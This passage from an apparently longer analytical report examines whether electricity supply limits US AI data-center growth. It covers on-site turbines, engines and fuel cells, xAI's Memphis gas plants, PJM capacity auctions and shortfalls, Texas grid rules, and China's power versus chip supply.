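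Waiting for the grid costs a cloud company much more than buying gas turbines. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a cloud company earns $10 million to $12 million a year from each megawatt, so opening 200 MW six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Gas turbines for 200 MW would cost about $400 million at the top of their price range. A company that can postpone its chip order loses less by waiting. But if the chips have already arrived, it could scrap the turbines after six months and still be better off than if it had waited.

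Whether that money buys earlier power depends on how many generators manufacturers can supply.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Pandey and colleagues compared the main options at the end of 2025. The combined-cycle cost in this table comes from Patel's interview.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine based on a jet engine | 30 to 60 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
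| Small industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | Weeks |
| Piston engine | 3 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months for the larger ones |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000 to $4,000 | Not given | Weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | About $1,500 | Until 2028 or 2029 | About 2 years |

xAI skipped the wait for delivery by renting. For Colossus it leased 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, along with 34 truck-mounted piston engines. Renting is the fastest route of all, but only while rental companies have machines to spare.

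Piston engines work like car engines but are much larger. They run cooler than turbines, so they need fewer rare alloys, and many companies already make similar engines for ships and backup generators. Their drawback is that a large data center needs many of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. If each needed minor servicing every 2,000 running hours, mechanics would have to service about six a day.

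Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that complicates air permits. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered. They cost about twice as much as turbines, and the cells need replacing every five or six years. The technology is also new at this scale, since the largest fuel cell plants running in late 2025 produced only tens of megawatts. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter's fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors to absorb sudden changes in demand, compared with an existing precedent of 58 MW.

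Solar panels with batteries burn no fuel, so they need no air permit. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada this way since June 2025, with 12 megawatts of panels, 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries and the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate it would be down for 70 hours a year, while the average US grid connection is down for about six.

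Land is a bigger obstacle to copying the design at gigawatt scale. Food & Water Watch's *Bidding Against Bezos* estimates that running a 1 GW data center continuously on solar power would take nearly 20,000 acres, or about 31 square miles. The group campaigns against data centers' energy use, but the figure is reasonable. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt needs about 4 GW of panels, which take up roughly 5 acres per megawatt.

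### How manufacturers responded

Turbine makers expanded cautiously because orders had collapsed after the last boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, just before that collapse. At the end of 2025, its successor, GE Vernova, planned to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Four Western companies make the turbine blades, and they would lose the most if demand fell again. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of turbines and transformers had tightened over the past year. By September 2026, buyers ordering a new turbine had to wait until after 2030 for delivery, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

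Buyers switched to other machines, including large engines and fuel cells. The number of manufacturers that had won large orders for on-site power at US data centers rose from 12 at the end of 2025 to 22 nine months later. Caterpillar was raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, planned to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Bloom Energy expected to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. This growth in supply is the strongest evidence against a cap, because it shows that high prices brought in new suppliers as well as determining who got the existing turbines.

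Resale prices suggest that turbines were scarce, but not scarce enough to make the computing unprofitable. In one deal, a buyer took over someone else's place in the delivery queue for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. If the 46% applied to the full cost of a turbine project, about $2,000 per kilowatt, it would add about $900 per kilowatt, less than half the extra that Patel thinks is worth paying.

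On-site plants still need much of the same electrical equipment as grid connections. Holbrook and colleagues think transformers and medium-voltage switchgear are becoming a bigger constraint than the generators. Installing piston engines also requires electricians, who are needed at the adjacent data center too.

### Getting more from the existing grid

Converting a bitcoin mine is another way to avoid the wait for a grid connection. As the delays at Denton showed, the developer still has to put up a new building or refit the old one for liquid cooling. The number of mines available to convert is also limited. A conversion can make a regional power shortage worse, because many miners shut down when power is expensive, while an AI data center would normally keep running.

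A new data center strains the grid most during the few hours when demand peaks. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new demand the grid could take if new customers cut back during those hours. They examined 22 grid regions that serve 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region's hourly demand, cutting it back whenever the total would have exceeded the seasonal peak that planners already expected. They then calculated how large the new load could be before these cuts exceeded a set share of its yearly electricity.

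| Share of yearly electricity given up | New load the grid could take | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's power equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but the cuts would mostly be partial and spread over more hours. The new customers could keep at least half their power in nearly 90% of the affected hours, which implies cuts in at least 40 hours a year.

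The study leaves out transmission limits and how long power plants take to start, so a region with spare generation might still be unable to deliver it to a particular site. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country could meet its demand without new plants and lines. Patel gives a larger figure, 200 GW, but he assumes that utilities would also add batteries and plants that run only at peak times.

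A data center can cut its use of the grid and keep computing by switching to batteries or its own generators. But grid planners can rely on this cut only if the customer is required to make it. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center behind the study, describes load flexibility as a "binding, enforceable commitment" and wrote in March 2026 that the next step was to show how it could work. In 2025, Google agreed with two utilities to reduce data centers' power use during high demand, though Canary Media called the idea largely untested. Ostrovsky objects that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

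Texas went furthest in writing rules for flexible connections. Under a framework that took effect in July 2026, a 150 MW data center can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator cut its draw to, say, 100 MW when lines are overloaded. The restriction ends once the utility has built enough transmission. A 1,000 MW campus with its own generators can also connect if it agrees never to draw more than, for example, 100 MW from the grid. Ontiveros and colleagues are cautious about how quickly flexible connections will spread elsewhere, because contracts and regulations have to change.

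### Doing without backup

Data centers traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, or all but five minutes a year. They backed up a reliable grid connection with enough batteries and diesel generators to run the whole site. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's own AI data centers now aim for just 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a gigawatt site.

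Training can tolerate these interruptions because large clusters break down often anyway. Patel says companies have to remove about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installing them, sometimes just to plug them back in. Microsoft uses no on-site generation or backup batteries for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, which has an unusually reliable grid connection.

Lower reliability standards help on-site power most. A 200 MW data center could run on 19 engines of 11 MW each, but a design that Pandey and colleagues describe has 26, so that the site can keep running when one fails while others are out for maintenance. A developer who accepts lower reliability can buy fewer spares and open sooner.

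By mid-2026 companies were accepting more interruptions for inference as well as training. Ontiveros and colleagues think tenants became more lenient partly because they had no alternatives. If so, the lower reliability standards are a sign that power was scarce. They also conflict with flexible grid connections, because a site without batteries or generators can cut its grid use only by stopping its computers.

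### Permits, gas and pollution

Spending more does less to speed up an air permit. The stricter review that Project Jupiter's developers tried to avoid can add years to a project. It starts at emissions of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls would reach that threshold at about 259 MW if it ran all year. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails a federal ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons, so the same equipment would reach it at about 26 MW. Developers can promise to run their generators less to stay under the threshold, but a data center needs power around the clock.

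Fuel cells can power a data center without waiting for a grid connection. One proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas got its permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. The permit doesn't show that the developer had a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

xAI's power plants in the Memphis area show both how fast on-site gas can be and who bears the cost. The company has used dozens of turbines there since 2024, some without permits, as Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports. It built Colossus 2 a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border and put the power plant on the other side, where the state let turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. By August 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the site, SemiAnalysis could count enough chillers for about 200 MW. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI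 had needed 15 months to build as much.

The health effects are a serious objection. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after the turbines arrived. The extra 10 cents an hour in the cost argument doesn't include this harm, because the neighbors bear it.

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents challenged the earlier exemption in federal court, and as of November the legal fights were still going on but hadn't stopped xAI from expanding. Other developers may be unable to copy xAI's schedule, though, because a January 2026 federal rule confirmed that turbines of this size must meet a federal emission standard even if portable.

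Access to gas depends heavily on the state. In Texas, a developer can build a pipeline with the approval of one state agency, plus federal permits for crossing water. One developer there budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, a small sum compared with the cost of a large data center. But the developer of a private pipeline can't force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can mean changing the route. In New Mexico, the pipeline for Project Jupiter missed its target date before construction had started.

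Financing is also difficult, especially for new developers. They once needed at most a few million dollars to secure a grid connection, but a dedicated power plant costs about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing. Lenders want the developer to have a tenant first, the tenant wants a believable opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on equipment.

### Running without a grid

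A data center off the grid has to keep its own supply steady. At Colossus 1, the chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings. Other sites use heavy spinning machines for the same purpose.

Short circuits are a less obvious danger. A circuit breaker trips when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can supply at most about twice theirs, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker. Sites that rely on these sources need extra equipment to handle short circuits safely.

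These problems have known solutions, which mostly add cost. At the Shackelford County campus, 2.3 GW of engines will supply 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Most of the difference is for cooling on hot days, and 10% to 17% is for spares.

### How much was running by late 2026

Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that US data centers had 4.9 GW of on-site gas plants in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. The figures come from Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects. Developers had announced more than 115 GW, so construction had not begun on most of it. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, a post in Cleanview's newsletter, Thomas (2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

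Holbrook and colleagues put the total at about 3 GW in September, but they describe it in one place as already running and in another as due by the end of the year. Their figure is consistent with Cleanview's because it measures the power used by computing equipment rather than the capacity of the generators. At Shackelford County's ratio of generator capacity to computing power, 3 GW of computing would need 4.9 GW of generators. The 3 GW is about a fifth of the IT power at the US sites that Epoch AI tracks, so the grid was still supplying most AI computing.

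SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to become more common soon because it forecasts a shortage of firm grid capacity. In June 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues predicted that on-site power would serve well over half of new US data centers from 2028. In March, Patel had expected about half by the end of the decade.

The forecast requires a large increase in construction. If annual additions grow at a steady rate from the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, the country will add about 42 GW in 2028. Supplying half of that from on-site plants would take about 35 GW of new generators that year, more than twice what Cleanview found under construction in November 2026. Developers still had time to start many of those plants, since engines and small turbines take only months to install once they arrive.

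Orders are less of a problem. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment by September, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter alone. This is more cautious than the "hundreds of gigawatts" of orders Patel had mentioned in March, though some buyers still had no site for their turbines. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and has promoted on-site gas since 2025, so it has an interest in high forecasts. If the order count is roughly right, manufacturers have enough orders to meet the forecast for 2028, and whether the plants open on time will depend more on permits, pipelines and electricians than on demand.

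## Grid reserves and electricity prices by region

Developers turned to on-site generators because public grids had so little firm power to spare. The grids' shrinking reserves are the best evidence for the predictions. PJM, whose territory stretches from New Jersey to Chicago and includes Northern Virginia, has held two auctions in a row that left it with less capacity than its reliability standard requires. It had never before had such a shortfall across its whole territory.

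### Why 86 gigawatts of new plants counts for much less

Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of power plants and batteries to the US grid in 2026, up from 53 GW in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Grid planners would count less than a third of it, because they count only accredited capacity, the output they expect when supply is tightest.

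PJM models demand, weather and breakdowns hour by hour, then rates each type of plant by how much it would help in the riskiest hours. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* gives solar panels that follow the sun only 7%, down from the 13% that CSIS cited in 2025. Winter demand is growing faster than summer demand, and it peaks around dawn, when panels produce little. A gas turbine gets 59%, or 76% if it can also burn oil, which suggests that PJM sees a risk of gas supplies failing.

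Batteries do better, but their value falls as a grid adds more of them. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover shortages of up to four hours, the remaining risk is longer shortages, which another four-hour battery does little to prevent.

PV Tech's *EIA* breaks the 2026 plan down by technology. Applying PJM's ratings to the whole country gives a rough estimate of its firm value:

| Type | Planned for 2026 (GW) | PJM's rating | Accredited capacity (GW) |
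|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 7% | 3.0 |
| Batteries (four-hour) | 24.3 | 57% | 13.9 |
| Onshore wind | 11.8 | 37% | 4.4 |
| Gas (combined-cycle) | 6.3 | 75% | 4.7 |
| Total | 85.8 | 30% | 26.0 |

Ratings differ by region, and in some congested parts of Texas planners give solar no credit. The 26 GW also excludes plant closures. In 2025 US gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW while coal capacity shrank by 4.4 GW, and combined fossil and nuclear capacity grew by only 0.8 GW, according to North American Clean Energy's *Renewables Were 26% of U.S. Electrical Generation and 36% of Installed Capacity*. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast a net gain of about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade.

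### PJM's auctions

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available during a year that runs from June to May, and pays some customers to promise to use less power when supply is tight. The price is per megawatt of accredited capacity per day. A 1,000 MW gas plant accredited at 75% of its capacity would receive about $8 million a year at the 2024/25 price and $91 million at the 2027/28 price.

The prices and margins in this table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is PJM's estimate of the price without a cap.

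| Year of supply | Price ($ per MW-day) | Target reserve margin | Margin secured | Price without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | no cap |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | no cap |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 529.80 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 554.72 |

The last three prices were all at the cap, so the small drop for 2028/29 reflects a lower cap, not easier supply. PJM also gives a margin of 14.4% for each of the last two years. That figure covers only the customers PJM supplies through the auction, while the table also includes utilities that arrange their own capacity.

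To set its requirement, PJM takes the forecast peak, adds the 20% reserve, and multiplies by the average rating of its plants. The figures for 2028/29 imply a peak of 166 GW and an average rating of 78.3%:

166.0 GW × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 156.0 GW

PJM secured 149.2 GW, so it was 6.8 GW short. For 2027/28, PJM (2025) first announced a shortfall of 6.6 GW, then later lowered the figure to 6.5 GW to account for customers who had agreed to use less power when prices are high.

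The rise from $28.92 exaggerates how unusual the later prices are, because $28.92 was the lowest price in the eleven auctions PJM lists. The price for 2018/19 was $164.77, about half the price for 2028/29. PJM also introduced stricter ratings in the auction where the price jumped to $269.92. But the market had tightened too. Unsold capacity from power plants and customers' promised cuts in electricity use fell from 8.5 GW in the 2024/25 auction to 1 GW in the auction for the following year.

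Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that errors in PJM's model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis rebuilt the model and sells access to its version. Even if the estimate is right, the errors would explain less than half of the rise in auction charges over that period.

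PJM's simulation without a price cap is the strongest support for the idea of a hard limit. The price for 2028/29 would have been 71% higher, but PJM would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. Even if it had accepted every offer, it would have been about 5.6 GW short. The simulation assumes that sellers would have made the same offers without a cap, though some might have offered more. PJM also held the auction only 23 months ahead instead of the usual three years or more, too late for anyone to start a large gas plant in response. Over two years in this region, higher prices could bring almost no additional firm capacity from the grid.

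### Why high prices brought so few new plants

Only 0.5 GW of the accredited capacity PJM bought for 2028/29 came from new plants or upgrades. Most of the increase over the previous auction came from higher ratings for existing plants and from plants that had not taken part before.

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) traces the shortage partly to the closure of 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced many of them while demand was flat, but the region had used up its surplus by the time data centers began to grow quickly. PJM describes the remaining obstacles as mostly physical and local. About 57 GW of projects had completed PJM's studies and had signed or received connection agreements, but many were stalled for other reasons. Since 2020, developers had canceled 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW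 of gas.

PJM has an interest in blaming something other than its own slow approvals. It acknowledges in its report that a plant opening by June 2027 would probably have had to apply between 2015 and 2021. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calculates that the 2025/26 auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. The two accounts are consistent if slow approvals caused much of the current shortage but permits, equipment and financing are now the larger obstacles.

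The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that uncertainty about data center demand and PJM's own rules also made new plants unappealing to investors. Each auction sets the price for only one year, but a gas plant lasts for decades. If the data centers are never built, the price could fall before the plant's owner has repaid the loan.

PJM therefore wants to hold a special purchase, called a backstop, that would give developers a much stronger reason to build than one year at $325 per MW-day. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. A 1,000 MW gas plant with a 75% rating would earn about $2.3 billion over 15 years at that price, before any revenue from selling electricity. The plant would cost about $1.5 billion to build, based on Patel's estimate for a combined-cycle plant.

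### How much of the shortfall depends on forecasts

PJM's requirement includes data centers that don't exist yet, so a change in the forecast can create or remove several gigawatts of shortage. In January 2026, weeks after the 2027/28 auction, PJM cut its forecast peak for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Under PJM's formula, lowering the peak by 4 GW would have reduced the requirement by about 3.7 GW, more than half of the shortfall PJM had just announced. PJM still raised its long-term forecast of annual growth in the summer peak from 2% to 2.4%.

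PJM's backstop purchase may shrink further. PJM originally planned in September 2026 to buy the 6.8 GW missing from its 2028/29 auction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's rules, accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. In October, PJM moved the start to March 1, 2027, and said it would recalculate the shortfall first (PJM, 2026). Analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

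If Jefferies is right, more than 90% of the gap could disappear without anyone building a power plant. That would weaken the case for a regional shortage in 2028, but power could still be limiting AI. A utility might drop a data center from its 2028 forecast because it can't connect the site until 2030, which would be evidence of a power limit, or because the developer never had a tenant, which would not.

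State consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor urged PJM to postpone its next capacity auction until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. In early December, PJM still planned to take bids from December 9 to 15 (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits*). PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a forecast peak of 171.9 GW, about 6 GW higher than in the previous auction, and a price cap of $337.83. Another shortfall would be stronger evidence that power limits AI scaling if the data centers in that forecast already had buildings and chips on order.

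### What scarce capacity costs an AI company

PJM's higher prices matter far less to AI companies than to its other customers. The increase from $28.92 to $333.44 per MW-day adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a data center that runs constantly. For the Nvidia B300 system that costs $2.37 per chip-hour, that is about 1% of the cost of computing. Without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have added about 2%. A price that high is good evidence that capacity is scarce, but an AI company wouldn't leave its chips switched off to avoid paying it.

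Other customers bear much of the cost. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's market, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions to existing and expected data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). That is at most $110 a year for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory, since some utilities had already secured capacity at other prices. SemiAnalysis reports that household power bills there have risen by about 20%, though it mainly blames the design of PJM's auctions.

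New data centers can still connect when a region is short of reserves. PJM (2026) explained in July that its shortfall means "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", not necessarily a failure to supply everyone. PJM aims to have enough capacity that supply falls short on only one day in ten years. If it connects more data centers than that standard allows, they can run normally most of the time, but blackouts in the region become more likely during a severe cold spell or heat wave.

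PJM's reserve target for 2021/22 was 14.7%, the same as the margin it secured for 2028/29. PJM has since raised the target considerably because it now sees more risk in winter, so meeting the old target doesn't prove that the new margin is safe. But whether reserves are adequate depends on how much risk planners accept.

Regulators could still turn thin reserves into a limit on AI. PJM is developing rules that would let large data centers connect if they agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. Bowring wants them to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction. With so little new capacity on offer, a strict version of his proposal could leave some data centers waiting for a power plant to open. PJM's backstop plan is milder, and Power Magazine reports that it would let states decide how to divide its remaining costs among customers, including data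 centers.

Public anger over electricity prices may matter more to AI companies than the prices themselves. Some states were considering moratoriums on new data centers, which would stop a company from building no matter how much it was willing to pay for power. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

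### Headroom across the country

Other grids besides PJM are also under strain. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, found in 2025 that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses faced capacity shortfalls over the next decade, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The finding covers a decade and includes parts of Canada, so it doesn't mean that half of the United States will run short by 2028. A developer who can choose a location could also look at the other ten areas, if those areas have suitable connections.

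NERC also worries about sudden swings in data center demand, which more power plants wouldn't solve. In 2024 a fault on a transmission line caused about 1,500 MW of data center demand to drop off the grid at once. Delaware Valley Journal reports that NERC compared the effect to a large nuclear plant suddenly switching on.

SemiAnalysis makes a more immediate prediction than NERC. It expects US headroom, the accredited capacity left after peak demand and required reserves, to turn negative by 2027. PJM's figures for 2027/28 already show negative headroom in its region. If data center construction grows steadily to the 84 GW a year that SemiAnalysis expects by 2030, the country will add about 236 GW of data centers over the five years from 2026. Accredited capacity would grow by only about 88 GW in that time if annual gains rise evenly from 15 to 20 GW.

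Even if data centers drew only 70% of their rated power at peak times, they would need about 165 GW, nearly twice the gain in accredited capacity, and other customers' demand is growing too. This is strong evidence that the grid alone can't support growth that fast under current reserve rules. The growth could still happen if data centers used on-site generators or agreed to reduce their demand at peak times.

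The national total may also omit some spare capacity. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that utilities often struggle to work out how much they have, and that skilled developers can find capacity that others have missed.

### Texas as a test

Connection requests in Texas far overstate real demand, since most of them must be speculative or duplicates. Data centers had asked to connect 143.5 GW by October 2025, according to Works in Progress. By April 2026, total requests had passed 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW and more than RAND had forecast for all the world's AI data centers in 2030.

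Many of these requests may also be withdrawn. Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of US connection requests made since 2000. If the same share were withdrawn in Texas, about 115 GW would remain, still more than the state's record peak demand. But a data center request can cost very little, so the share withdrawn could easily be higher this time.

Texas has also added power quickly. Its maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and its batteries grew from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, lets new plants connect before all transmission upgrades are ready, as long as they reduce output when lines are overloaded. Texas doesn't hold capacity auctions like PJM's, so its power plants rely on high prices during shortages to recover their costs.

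These figures are rated output, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.5 GW of new accredited capacity in PJM's last auction. Solar also helps little after sunset, and ERCOT has forecast that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. Still, Texas shows that connection speed depends heavily on a region's rules. A shortage in PJM is therefore weak evidence for a nationwide cap, especially when a developer can build in either place.

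### China has power but fewer chips

China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to a Climate Energy Finance count quoted in Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of it, so the firm capacity was far smaller. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants, more than nine times the growth in US gas capacity in 2025.

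Despite this advantage in power, Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A shortage of advanced chips is the likely reason, because US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced accelerators, and Huawei's own chips are less capable and harder to make in large numbers.

The comparison supports Musk's decision to leave China out of his prediction that the supply of chips would grow faster than the electricity supply. But a single site is limited evidence about a whole country, and a smaller data center would have less computing capacity even with the best chips. The comparison also can't show whether American companies, which can buy far more advanced chips, will run out of power first.
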